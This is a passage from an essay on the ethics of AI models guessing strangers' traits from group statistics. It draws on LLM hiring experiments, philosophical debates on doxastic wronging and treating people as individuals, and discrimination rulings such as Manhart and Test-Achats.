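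The models seem to have generalised from early luck. If a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, the model kept choosing Tufa doctors and learned little about the other groups. Which group got which jobs mostly varied between runs, as expected if the pattern came from chance successes rather than from the groups' names. Wu and colleagues also checked the models' first choices, before any feedback, and concluded that the models had no prior associations. This is less certain for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 on that check across 400 pooled choices. Chance alone would give only about 0.02 if the model had picked the groups about equally often.

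Sorting didn't lower the models' scores, though, because with equal groups every policy averages 36 successes in 40 rounds. A model that repeats what worked isn't playing badly. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with success rates from 75 to 90 per cent. Afterwards the models named the best group for a job 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds to 80 didn't help. But the task is very hard, since even a player who tried every group equally often would see each combination of group and job class only five times in 80 rounds. That player would pick the right group about 40 per cent of the time.

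Several changes reduced the sorting:

- Paying a bonus for variety worked best. It started at 1 point and shrank with each further hire from the same group for the same class of job. Almost every model then sorted less than random hiring would, though Gemini remained biased.
- Lowering the success rate to 10 per cent helped, since a first choice that fails gives no reason to repeat it. With more realistic rates, which differed between jobs, GPT-4o again sorted well above the random level.
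- In a similar game about resettling refugees, giving each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42.
- Asking the models to be fair helped less than the bonus, and not always. Making their choices more random or having them reason step by step made little difference.

The bonus changes what the model is rewarded for, not what it infers, and it lowers the number of successful hires if groups really do suit different jobs. The effect of age and education is more useful for deciding whether a model should guess, because most models relied less on the group when they had relevant information about the individual.

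### How far this carries over to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthplace usually gets no feedback and makes no further choices based on the result, so it can't build up a new stereotype the way the models did in the hiring game. The experiment applies more directly to an AI agent that keeps a record of past hires and uses it to choose the next one.

Arrow's mechanism doesn't transfer easily to language models either. Workers in Coate and Loury's model train less because they know what standard they will face, whereas people rarely know what a language model assumes about them. Some guesses can't affect behaviour at all, because they concern things people can't change, such as where they were born. But workers could be discouraged from training without knowing how a language model reasons. If language models screened most job applications, members of a group might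 notice that training seldom got their friends a job. That would take a great many screening decisions, and occasional wrong answers in conversation wouldn't be enough.

A person who misses a first job because of a model's guess also misses the experience, whether or not anyone knows about the guess, so they are a weaker candidate when the next model evaluates them. Experiments support the first step, in which group identity affects a model's judgment of an applicant. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT score a large sample of résumés with real-world work histories and randomly drawn social identities, and reports clear evidence of social biases. In a study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 also recommended people with certain names for lower-status jobs. Neither experiment can show whether biased judgments lead to weaker careers, because the applicants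 were invented.

When employers' models all make the same guess, an applicant rejected by one firm is less likely to be hired by another. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 60 per cent chance of rejection at each of ten firms. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.6 per cent. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 60 per cent. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that separate copies of a model agree about real groups. They replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically linked to each. GPT-4o's score on a measure of how much a group's jobs varied between runs then fell from 0.56 to 0.14. The copies mostly repeated the same prejudice about real groups, whereas their prejudices about invented groups differed and so might partly cancel out across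 employers.

A developer whose model serves thousands of employers is better placed than any one employer to counter beliefs that create group differences. Coate and Loury note that a single employer who understood how its policy shaped its workers' choices would experiment with different standards to test its beliefs. A small firm that hires from a common pool of workers has no such influence on their choices, but a widely used model might.

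Repeated text can spread a false belief about a group without changing the group. If 60 per cent of a group come from one country and a model always names that country, its answers imply that everyone in the group comes from there. If such answers make up a tenth of the relevant text used to train the next model, the apparent share rises to 64 per cent; if they make up half, it rises to 80 per cent. A model that answered "60 per cent" would not cause this drift. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) examines the general problem in terms of cultural attractors, the forms that stories tend to settle into as they are retold. This repetition would produce Bohren's inaccurate discrimination rather than Arrow's self-confirming kind, because wrong answers about birthplaces cannot change where anyone was born. Accurate records would still expose the error if people checked them instead of asking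 another model.

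## The case that a well-supported guess can still wrong the person

A guess can seem to wrong the person it is about even when it rests on accurate figures and changes nothing about the group, and some philosophers think it really can wrong them. Many of them start from an example in Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011), in which a woman at the Cosmos Club took John Hope Franklin for an attendant. Gendler points out that, whatever the woman did wrong, she doesn't seem to have ignored the base rate.

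Gendler then prompts her readers to make a similar guess. Before she mentions Franklin's race, she tells them that he wrote *From Slavery to Freedom* and that a woman at a Washington club ordered him to fetch her coat. She bets that most have already concluded he is black. *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others* reports the same inconsistency in experiments, where participants condemned someone for a group-based judgement and then made it themselves.

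Gendler therefore sees a dilemma for people who reject racial stereotypes but live in a society where race predicts a good deal. If they avoid learning the regularities, they neglect base rates and predict badly. If they learn them, the associations come to mind whether or not they endorse them, and suppressing them takes effort. She cites experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson, in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a black experimenter than after talking to a white one. Students with stronger negative associations did worst.

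You can take the second course without accepting a racist belief. You can know who works at the club, and notice the association influencing you, without concluding that the man in front of you is an attendant. The philosophers who followed Gendler asked whether drawing that conclusion would itself wrong him.

### A waiter with accurate statistics

The club is an awkward test case because Franklin was wearing a suit and the attendants wore uniforms. Gendler suggests that the woman's guess may have been rational even so, but this is doubtful. Suppose that 95 per cent of the black people present are attendants, that one attendant in 100 is out of uniform, and that no member wears one. For a black man in a suit, the chance of being an attendant is then

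(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) = 16%

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, offers an example without this problem. A waiter named Spencer complains online that people call him racist for believing that a black diner will tip worse than his white diners. He links to studies showing that black diners tip substantially less on average. Basu supposes that he hasn't cherry-picked his evidence and bears no one ill will. She asks the reader to grant that he still seems to wrong the diner, then tries to explain how.

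Basu argues that Spencer can wrong the diner even if he doesn't give worse service. In her example, a security guard called Jake believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he does nothing because he hates his employer. Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. She answers the objection that Jada will never find out by saying that a man whose partner cheats on him is wronged even if he never learns of it. This shows that someone can be wronged without knowing it, but cheating is an act, so the comparison can't show that a belief alone can wrong someone.

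### Wronging someone by believing something

*Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) names and defines the idea. Doxastic wronging happens when one person wrongs another by what she believes about him. The wrong is done to a particular person, lies in the belief itself rather than in anything that comes before or after it, and depends on the belief's content.

In their main example, you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. You don't drink at a reception, but a guest spills wine on your sleeve. When you get home, your spouse smells it, and you can see that she thinks you have started drinking again. Her belief is based on the smell and your history, not on group statistics. You feel wounded, even though you understand why she believes it. An apology for the look on her face, or for not asking first, would seem hollow if she still believed it. Basu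 and Schroeder infer that she should apologise for the belief itself.

An old objection is that beliefs can't wrong anyone because nobody chooses what to believe. If a tornado destroys only your house, you may feel singled out, but the tornado hasn't wronged you, because it has no control over its path. We may have just as little control over our beliefs if the evidence determines them. Basu and Schroeder reply that evidence alone rarely settles what we believe. If someone shows Neil unsolicited proof that Taylor Swift has a dog called Taylor Swift, and he doesn't care, he need not form any belief about it. Our interests affect which beliefs we form, and Basu and Schroeder think moral considerations can too.

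Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, adds an example from the television comedy *Grace and Frankie*. Grace is ready to apologise for the harsh things she said about her daughters in an interview, but one daughter tells her the problem is that she believed what she said. Basu says the daughters would have had a different complaint if Grace had been lying to save the family company.

### Raising the bar for evidence

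Moral encroachment is the view that how much evidence you need to justify a belief depends partly on the moral stakes. Basu traces the argument to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that we should demand more evidence for the safety of a drug with a lethal ingredient than for the soundness of a machine that stamps belt buckles. Some risk of error always remains, and a mistake about the drug could kill people.

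For decisions, the reasoning is easy to write down. If acting on a claim gains b when the claim is true and costs c when it is false, you should act only if its probability p satisfies

p > c / (b + c)

The two-thirds bar for Coate and Loury's employers follows from this rule. If the loss from a mistake is 9 times the gain from being right, the bar is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times the gain, the bar is 99 per cent. Few people object to using this rule to decide how to act. Encroachment is controversial because it applies a similar rule to belief, and most philosophers have held that only evidence and other considerations that bear on truth can justify a belief.

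Supporters of encroachment disagree about which moral stakes affect whether a belief is justified. According to Basu, Sarah Moss counts the risks of a belief but not the harms it would do even if true. Basu sees no reason to count only one kind of moral consideration. Bolinger, writing about racial generalisations, starts from cases where the evidence makes a claim very probable, yet it seems one shouldn't believe it.

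Encroachment is the view that morality changes what counts as enough evidence. You can accept it without believing that beliefs can wrong people, and vice versa. Rudner's scientist, for example, needs strong evidence because people might die, but the scientist's belief doesn't wrong anyone.

Basu and Schroeder accept both claims and use one to support the other. They notice that "I'm sorry I believed it, though my evidence was impeccable" is a poor apology, and conclude that a belief can't wrong anyone if it meets every standard of evidence. But the guess about Franklin, as they describe it, has better statistical support than many everyday beliefs. To count it as unjustified, they require stronger evidence only where the moral stakes are high, because requiring it everywhere would rule out most of what we believe about the weather and the news.

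Basu later allowed that a belief might wrong someone even when the evidence for it is good enough. She compares this to scientists who meet Rudner's higher standard for a drug that still kills people. She says they have done all they could as far as evidence goes, but they still bear some moral responsibility.

### What a 70 per cent base rate allows

Suppose that 70 per cent of some group tip badly, and a waiter knows only that a diner belongs to it. Suppose too that an ordinary belief needs a probability above 90 per cent, and a morally serious one needs more than 99 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrative, since philosophers don't agree on any number.

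| | "She will tip badly" | "There is a 70% chance she will tip badly" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | Unjustified | Justified, on Phelps's reasoning |
| Moral encroachment | Unjustified | Usually unaffected |
| Doxastic wronging | Can wrong her | Disputed |

Moral encroachment makes no difference to the flat belief here, because a base rate of 70 per cent is too low to justify the belief even by the ordinary standard. It would matter at 95 per cent, which meets the ordinary standard but not the higher one. At 99.5 per cent the evidence meets both, so Basu and Schroeder would have to say that the belief doesn't wrong the diner, while Basu's later view allows that it might.

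Encroachment mostly doesn't apply to a stated probability. Under the higher standard of evidence, the waiter shouldn't conclude that the diner will tip badly, but he has no reason to lower his estimate from 70 per cent to 40, which would just be less accurate. It is harder to say whether the estimate can wrong her. Basu holds that beliefs wrong people because they commit the believer to something being true, and an estimate of 70 per cent doesn't commit the waiter to the claim that she will tip badly, though she might still resent it.

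### The argument that no belief wrongs anyone

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, build their case on that resentment. Suppose your spouse smells the wine and her confidence that you have been drinking rises from 10 to 80 per cent, but she stops short of believing it. You would probably still be hurt and want an apology. You might feel the same if she believed only that you had *probably* been drinking, or if she couldn't make up her mind. Your complaint seems to be the same each time, so Enoch and Spectre want one explanation for all these cases. Basu and Schroeder can explain only the case of outright belief, because requiring more evidence for belief doesn't stop the smell of wine from being evidence.

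Someone could cover the other cases by saying that a belief or estimate can wrong a person even when the evidence fully supports it. Enoch and Spectre think the drawbacks of this view are too great. The final moral verdict on such a belief would contradict the final verdict based on evidence, with nothing to decide between them. It would also be hard to knowingly follow the moral verdict. A person would have to think, "The evidence clearly shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I'm confident he didn't because he is my friend."

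They also argue that the theory could imply that it is wrong to believe the theory. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned that setting morality against rationality plays into right-wing stories about thought police. If she is right, believing the theory does moral damage, and under the theory that could be a reason not to believe it.

Basu responds that human life is full of competing demands, so this conflict shouldn't surprise us. She answers Saul by combining the two doctrines, since under encroachment a justified belief already takes account of the moral stakes. The charge of incoherence is strong against a duty to believe the opposite of what the evidence shows, but much weaker against a duty to withhold judgment. Your spouse can think the smell is a bad sign and still refuse to conclude anything until you have talked. But this doesn't help with probabilities, because once she has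 noticed the smell, she can't easily avoid finding drinking more likely than before.

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, offer a newer option based on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can leave more than one attitude reasonable. They keep the idea that practical factors can shift a kind of threshold for belief, but in a subtly different way from encroachment. If your spouse could reasonably either believe the worst of you or suspend judgement, concern for you could settle which they do without making the evidence any weaker.

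Enoch and Spectre still have to explain why the original examples are so convincing. Part of their answer is that your spouse has duties related to the belief, such as hearing you out before she makes up her mind. They also think you want something that nobody can owe you. You want her to look at the evidence and see that you are sober, rather than ignore it out of loyalty. They compare this to wanting someone to find you attractive. That may matter enormously to you, but nobody wrongs you by not being attracted to you. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because people do expect apologies for beliefs.

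### Does following the evidence rule out the bad guesses?

Guesses about strangers may need less explaining than guesses about a spouse. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* discusses the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, held because most women there are. According to a 2020 podcast episode about the article, Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner*, Gardiner argues that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, not because they are immoral, and that people who followed the evidence wouldn't hold them.

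Spencer may well be making this kind of mistake. He bases a belief about one diner on studies that compare average tips. Suppose tips in both groups follow a bell curve and the averages are half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation measures how widely tips vary within a group). A randomly chosen black diner would then tip less than a randomly chosen white diner only about 64 per cent of the time. So even if his statistics are accurate, Spencer could be unjustified in expecting a poor tip from the person at his table.

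Enoch and Spectre break this kind of inference into steps. Imagine that you are not white and are a guest at a party where nearly all the other guests are white and nearly all the staff are not. Another guest can move through four thoughts:

1. Nearly all the guests are white and nearly all the staff are not.
2. A non-white person picked arbitrarily here is unlikely to be a guest.
3. This person is unlikely to be a guest.
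4. This person is not a guest.

They see nothing wrong with the first thought, since anyone who wanted to change how the work is divided would have to believe it. The second follows easily. To reach the third, the other guest has to assume that you are typical of the non-white people in the room, and knowing nothing unusual about you doesn't show that you are. The estimate is also fragile. In the calculation about Franklin's suit, it falls from 95 per cent to 16 once someone notices his clothes.

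This objection to the third thought is hard to reconcile with Phelps, whose best estimate for a person about whom nothing else is known is the group figure. Someone who applied that figure to every non-white person in the room would be right on average, but could still have very little evidence about you. Phelps's reasoning supports "unlikely" if it means a provisional estimate that the guest will drop as soon as you say something, but Enoch and Spectre are right to ask for more evidence if it means a settled view of you.

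Basu doesn't think good reasoning is enough. As she presents Gardiner's view, the woman at the Cosmos Club went wrong by ignoring a relevant alternative, that Franklin was a member. On this view, an alternative is relevant if it is true or if people often go wrong by overlooking it. Basu answers that the mistake wasn't common, because at a club with almost no black members, people who took a black man for an attendant would seldom have been wrong. If Franklin really had been an attendant, the alternative would also have been false, but she thinks it would still have been racist not to consider it.

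Her reply is strongest when base rates are very lopsided. With a base rate of 70 per cent, three people in ten are exceptions, and anyone who ignores them is reasoning badly whatever the moral stakes. Most group-based guesses from a name have base rates much closer to 70 per cent than to 99, so Gardiner can condemn them, when they are stated flatly, without appealing to morality.

### Does a language model believe anything about a stranger?

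*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) extends the debate to machines. It treats belief mainly as a tendency to reason and act as if something were true. Ma and Valton think readers who don't want to attribute beliefs to software can substitute "belief-like states" with little loss.

Their main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, got a 3. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score by itself wronged Borden. One finds it very intuitive that it did, while the other does not share that intuition about a score that nobody ever saw or acted on.

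A chatbot's guess about a stranger fits their definition less well than a risk score does. When Claude sent its best wishes to "Suchitra", it acted for one sentence as if that were the name of Mukunda's wife, but it treated the name as a probable mistake as soon as he asked about it. A model that saved the name in its notes and later used it to address a birthday card would come closer to believing it.

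The probabilities inside a model can't be enough to wrong someone. Any model can produce probabilities for the religion or birthplace of anyone with a name, so if those were enough, it would be wronging billions of people before anybody had asked about them.

Many of the best examples of doxastic wronging also depend on a relationship, such as a marriage. Marušić and White (2018) argue in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* that to understand such wrongs we have to see beliefs as ways of relating to one another. They borrow the idea of a participant stance from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished being involved with people from observing them as objects. A model probably doesn't relate to a stranger in this way when it processes a surname.

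If a model did wrong someone, there would still be the question of who is responsible. Ma and Valton think that for now the people who design or deploy an AI system will generally be responsible for its beliefs. They speculate that this may change, and that future systems could even bear more responsibility than humans do, for example because a machine might be able to delete something that a person couldn't choose to forget.

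### Telling the user

A model can tell someone its guess whether or not it believes it. Grace's daughters would have had a complaint about a lie, though a different complaint, and a man whom a chatbot calls Russian because his surname ends in -kov can object that it presented a guess as knowledge. Enoch and Spectre could agree with him, since they deny only that beliefs wrong people and accept that moral duties govern what people do. The user may then believe the answer, much as a judge may adopt a risk score. If beliefs can wrong people, the user's belief can wrong the man even if the model has no beliefs.

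A developer can also let moral stakes affect what a model says without accepting any theory of moral encroachment. The developer could use the rule c / (b + c) to decide when a model may state something without hedging, with a higher threshold for a stranger's religion than for his likely first language. Ma and Valton suggest a further requirement for reporting probabilities. A medical program might need more tests, or more reliable ones, before reporting a 75 per cent chance of terminal cancer than before reporting the same chance of flu. A chatbot that has only a name can't test the name further, but it can ask the user for more information or search for the person.

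Enoch and Spectre's four thoughts also affect how to word an estimate. "About 70 per cent of people with this surname come from Bulgaria" is a claim about a group, and the figures can fully support it. "There is a 70 per cent chance that he comes from Bulgaria" applies the figure to one man, which raises the question of whether he is typical. The difference is small, but the first wording lets the user decide what follows about him.

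On Basu and Schroeder's account, a belief that amounts to knowledge never wrongs anyone, which implies that privacy can't be a right to stop others from knowing things about you. Basu later suggested that there may be a moral risk in getting things right, for instance when someone looks up a person whose private details a stranger has published online. But if an employer learns from a chatbot's correct guess that an applicant is probably gay, we can object to the disclosure without a theory of belief. We can also object if a model ranks the applicant lower because of the guess without disclosing it. The dispute over doxastic wronging, or whether beliefs themselves can wrong people, would matter only for a guess that a model never outputs or uses.

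## The case for treating people as individuals, in ethics and discrimination law

People who complain of being judged by their group usually mind how they were treated more than what someone privately believed about them, and they ask to be treated as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) gives an example from Philadelphia in 1965. Managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter, told their staff to stop serving some rowdy young customers, and the staff began turning away anyone who looked queer. More than 150 people came to a sit-in. The Janus Society, a gay rights group, handed out leaflets saying that it cared about "the worth of an individual" and how that person behaved.

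Beeghly points out that the complaint would still be valid even if young queer customers were rowdier on average. The staff could have thrown out anyone who misbehaved and served everyone else. A duty to treat people as individuals would therefore limit accurate guesses as well as mistaken ones, though philosophers and courts disagree about how much it should limit them.

### Why it can't mean avoiding generalisations

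Taken literally, the duty to treat people as individuals would forbid judging anyone by a group they belong to. Beeghly gives the example of a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store. The girl sees a stranger in uniform and assumes that the stranger works there and will help her. She has judged someone by apparent group membership, but it is hard to believe she has done anything wrong.

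Schauer argued that no one could follow a rule against judging individuals by generalizations about groups. Even a nursing diploma is evidence of an applicant's ability only because most people who hold one can nurse.

A milder version forbids treating people *merely* as examples of a type. Treating them that way might mean refusing to change your mind about them whatever you learn. Beeghly thinks this version permits too much. Some of Dewey's staff might have happily revised their opinion of a customer they met outside work, but they still turned him away. Claude's readiness to give up the name "Suchitra" doesn't make its original guess acceptable either.

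### Using everything you know

Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* discusses a case in which Muhammad applies to a prestigious college where Parker is head of admissions. Parker glances at Muhammad's CV and discards it because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate and he doesn't want to risk admitting a criminal.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that you treat someone as an individual if you base your treatment of them on all the relevant information reasonably available to you, whether or not it is statistical. By this standard, Parker went wrong by barely looking at Muhammad's CV, even though he could have learned more from it than from Muhammad's name.

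Under this definition, group statistics are part of the relevant information, so someone who ignored a useful base rate would also fail to treat people as individuals. An employer who followed Phelps's formula would be treating applicants as individuals, even when the formula gave two people with the same score different estimates. Many people would say those applicants were not being treated as individuals.

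Beeghly objects that the definition also applies to objects. If Fatima ignores evidence about a cup in her cupboard, she fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody thinks she has wronged it. Something else has to explain why the same failure can wrong a person. Lippert-Rasmussen can accept the objection, since he doesn't think that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. He thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. If he is right, the slogan "treat people as individuals" doesn't help determine who is worse off because of a guess.

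### Evidence of a person's choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that what is special about people is their autonomy, the capacity to shape their own lives. He accepts that we have to generalise, but thinks we owe it to people to recognise that they partly shape who they are.

In a 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal, Eidelson sets out two conditions for treating people as individuals. The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how someone has used their autonomy. He compares ignoring this evidence to assessing a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. The agency condition requires leaving room for people to choose differently in future.

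Beeghly explains the agency condition with the example of a woman at a party where there is a baby. If you predict that she will pick up the baby on the grounds that biology compels women to love babies, you treat her as having no say in the matter. But you can also base the prediction on the fact that women often do this, and be quite confident in it while still accepting that it is up to her.

Parker violates the character condition, because Muhammad's CV records some of what he has chosen to do with his life. Eidelson also applies the condition beyond race, giving the example of an employer who rejects an applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

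He also uses the account to argue against colour-blindness, the view that officials should never consider race. He says respect for autonomy can require you to consider more facts about a person, but never to ignore true and relevant ones. Sometimes you need to consider race to understand someone's choices. For example, if teachers' prejudice has lowered black students' marks, an admissions officer who ignores race will underrate what those students achieved.

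Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy and individuality are the same. Someone who wrongfully locks you up disregards your autonomy, but not necessarily your individuality. They say instead that we should notice people's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause their actions. A race or a sex isn't an agent, so someone who judges you by it alone, without evidence of what you think or intend, disregards your individuality. They make an exception for groups that act together. People sometimes act through such groups, so it can be a mistake not to treat them as members. The exception doesn't cover people who merely share a name, such as Muhammad, because they don't act together.

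### When there is only a name

Now suppose Muhammad sent no CV and Parker can't get one. By Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, Parker can use the base rate and still treat Muhammad as an individual, because he has ignored no available information. He satisfies Eidelson's character condition for the same reason, and he satisfies the agency condition if he remembers that Muhammad can choose how to behave. So two of the best-known accounts of the duty allow a guess when nothing else is known, which is when a language model is most likely to guess. Munch and Knudsen's account is stricter, because a surname isn't evidence of what Muhammad intends, even when Parker has no other evidence.

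Beeghly notes that whether information is reasonably available depends on how much effort and risk it takes to find out. A waiter at Dewey's who chatted with a customer he had orders to turn away might have lost his job. A chatbot can usually ask the user without that risk, so Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts excuse fewer of its guesses than they first seem to.

Beeghly thinks both accounts are too lenient. She imagines a man brought up in a closed sect who rides past the protest at Dewey's on a bus and thinks the protesters are degenerate paedophiles. He can't get off to talk to them, and he has never met anyone who could have corrected him. He may therefore satisfy both definitions, although he has plainly wronged the protesters. She concludes that the duty to treat people as individuals can explain only some wrongful stereotyping, and only with the help of a deeper value such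 as respect. Her example shows that someone can do wrong even with no better evidence within reach, but it doesn't count against accurate guesses, since the man's stereotype is false as well as hateful.

Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended* quotes the computer scientist Philip Resnik's example of three statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three are true, but it would be rude to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that language models have no basis for telling these statements apart, because they learn all three from how often words appear together. That is plausible for models trained only on word frequencies, but developers also train models on examples of good and bad answers, which can teach them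 some of our conventions.

In the comments, Resnik considers a bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's group. The bank is using

P(default | group)

when it could use

P(default | group, income, savings, past loans)

He says that leaving out the other facts treats the group as the only property that matters. This is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's complaint about Parker, and it has the same limit. If the bank really knows only the group, it has left nothing out. Resnik adds that using a single property is fine for some groups, such as people who wear blue, but not for others. He doesn't explain why.

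### Mogensen on secret profiling

In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen asks whether it would be wrong for police to secretly stop more black drivers, using accurate statistics and without prejudice. Many objections to racial profiling are about resentment, stigma or the insulting message it sends, and these seem to require that people know about it. Eidelson has accepted that secret profiling might, in some imaginary circumstances, face no substantial moral objection. Mogensen thinks most opponents would still object, and he offers an explanation of why that doesn't depend on what other evidence is available. The question of whether secret profiling is wrong also arises when a model ranks an applicant lower because of a name without disclosing it.

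His rule of fairness applies when you treat one person worse than you would treat another. Doing so is wrong to some degree if:

- you do it because of a judgement that bears on what the person deserves
- that judgement rests on a trait they aren't responsible for
- they also aren't responsible for your using the trait against them.

If you guess that a woman is shorter than a man, you haven't judged her in this sense, because nobody deserves anything for their height. A casting director who wants a black actress for *A Raisin in the Sun* isn't judging anyone's talent by race. The police can also look for a South Asian man if the victim described the mugger as South Asian. If the man they stop is the mugger, they are looking for someone of his ethnicity because of what he did.

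The rule makes no exception for people who lack better information, so Parker breaks it even if he knows only Muhammad's name. But it doesn't cover a guess about someone's birthplace or his wife's name, as long as what he deserves doesn't depend on it. Mogensen therefore distinguishes a chatbot's harmless guesses from its harmful ones by what they are used to judge, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson distinguish them by the evidence behind them.

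Mogensen thinks this kind of unfairness is fairly minor on its own. When an insurer charges a young man more because young men drive dangerously, it treats him a little unfairly, but other considerations can justify it. Schauer's sports-car owner has a weaker complaint, since he chose the car. Mogensen thinks profiling black Americans is much worse because there is more reason to avoid an act if it belongs to a pattern of similar acts that together produce a terrible outcome. For example, thousands of commuters' cars make a city's air foul, even though no single car makes a noticeable difference. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of many torturers who each turn a dial so slightly that the victim can't feel the change, but who together cause agony.

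The terrible outcome Mogensen has in mind is the oppression of a group. He also considers whether injustices add up over one person's life. For example, New Jersey troopers stopped Dr Elmo Randolph more than 50 times on his way to and from work between 1991 and 2000 and never gave him a ticket. But if all unfair treatment of the same person counted together, it would also be worse to charge a black man extra for car insurance because he is male than to charge a white man extra for the same reason. Mogensen finds that odd, so he counts only the injustices that people suffer as members of the oppressed group.

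This part of the argument assumes that acts which make no difference individually can make one together, which is disputed. A reviewer also objected that people contribute very unequally to racial oppression, while Parfit's torturers all contribute equally. Mogensen replied that torturers who turn the dial further deserve more blame, but those who turn it once still do wrong. A model that marks down the same names for thousands of employers would contribute a lot to the harm.

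### Higher pension contributions for women

American employment law is stricter than most of these accounts. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension plan run by the city's Department of Water and Power. Men and women with the same pay and service received the same monthly pension. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more, so the department made them contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men and deducted the contributions from their pay.

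Both sides accepted the statistic as "unquestionably true", but the court held that the plan broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had paid the higher contributions throughout their careers and would get nothing extra in return.

The department couldn't have known which women they were. The court acknowledged this, and also that men would partly subsidise women if everyone paid the same. If all the employees had earned the same salary, and men had contributed $100 a month, women would have contributed $114.84. A single rate that raised the same total would be

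(10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $114.84) / 12,000 = $102.47

Each man would pay about 2.5 per cent more, and each woman about 11 per cent less. The court didn't consider such a subsidy unusual. In group insurance, healthy people already pay for the sick, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. The court said that only habit makes one of these subsidies seem less fair than another.

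The department's defence resembles Aigner and Cain's test for economic discrimination, which is whether each group as a whole gets what its productivity warrants. Women as a group got back what they paid in. The court rejected this comparison between groups because the law protects individuals rather than classes. It also noted that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race, so the same defence would have allowed employers to charge by race.

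The judgment goes further than Eidelson's idea. The court suggested that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in life expectancy, but the department had considered only sex. Eidelson could criticise the department for ignoring smoking, which is a choice. He would have less to say against a plan that considered both smoking and sex. The court, however, asked whether a person's treatment would have been different "but for that person's sex". A plan that charges women more for being women fails that test even if it also considers other facts.

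The court limited the effect of its decision. It said an employer could set aside equal contributions and let retirees buy the largest pension they could find on the open market. It also refused to order refunds of past contributions, because pension managers could reasonably have thought their plans lawful and a sudden bill might have fallen on other workers and retirees. Five years later, in a case about an Arizona state plan, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) ruled that employers couldn't offer women smaller monthly pensions for the same contributions either.

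### Insurance prices in Europe

The European Union applied a similar rule to insurers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that, under contracts made after 21 December 2007, insurers couldn't charge individuals different premiums or pay them different benefits based on their sex. But the directive let member states opt out. JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that they could allow proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in the risk and insurers had relevant and accurate data.

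Belgium had used this option, and the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it. On 1 March 2011 the EU's highest court struck the option down, even though it already required accurate statistics, as Phelps's defence does. From 21 December 2012, insurers could no longer set different premiums or benefits for women and men (European Women's Lobby, 2011).

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) found the exception incompatible with the articles on discrimination and sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights because it had no time limit. The ruling is weaker support than *Manhart* for a general duty to treat people as individuals, since it doesn't rule out a temporary exception. It also hurt some of the people who had benefited from the statistics. Mogensen cites a 2012 Guardian article whose headline warned women of a £300 rise in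 car insurance premiums.

Both cases concern pay and prices, and neither stops anyone from saying that women live longer on average or from telling a particular woman that she will probably outlive her husband. A chatbot that guesses a stranger's sex in conversation doesn't break the rule in either case. But if an American employer used the same guess to set someone's pay, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the model was right about women in general. European data protection law does cover statements about people, but it deals with whether they are accurate.

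### What people think of using base rates

Many people endorse a strict version of the principle, at least for the police. Mogensen cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67 per cent of Americans said that racial profiling of motorists was never justified. The figure was 72 per cent for catching shoplifters but 53 per cent for airport security, which suggests that some people are willing to make exceptions when mistakes could kill many people.

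The psychologists Jack Cao and Mahzarin Banaji have studied how people apply the principle. In experiments published in 2016, they told participants that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other was a nurse. When asked directly, participants tended to say that the two were equally likely to be the doctor. But on a test of quick associations, they linked Jonathan more readily with being a doctor, even after they had learned that Elizabeth was the doctor.

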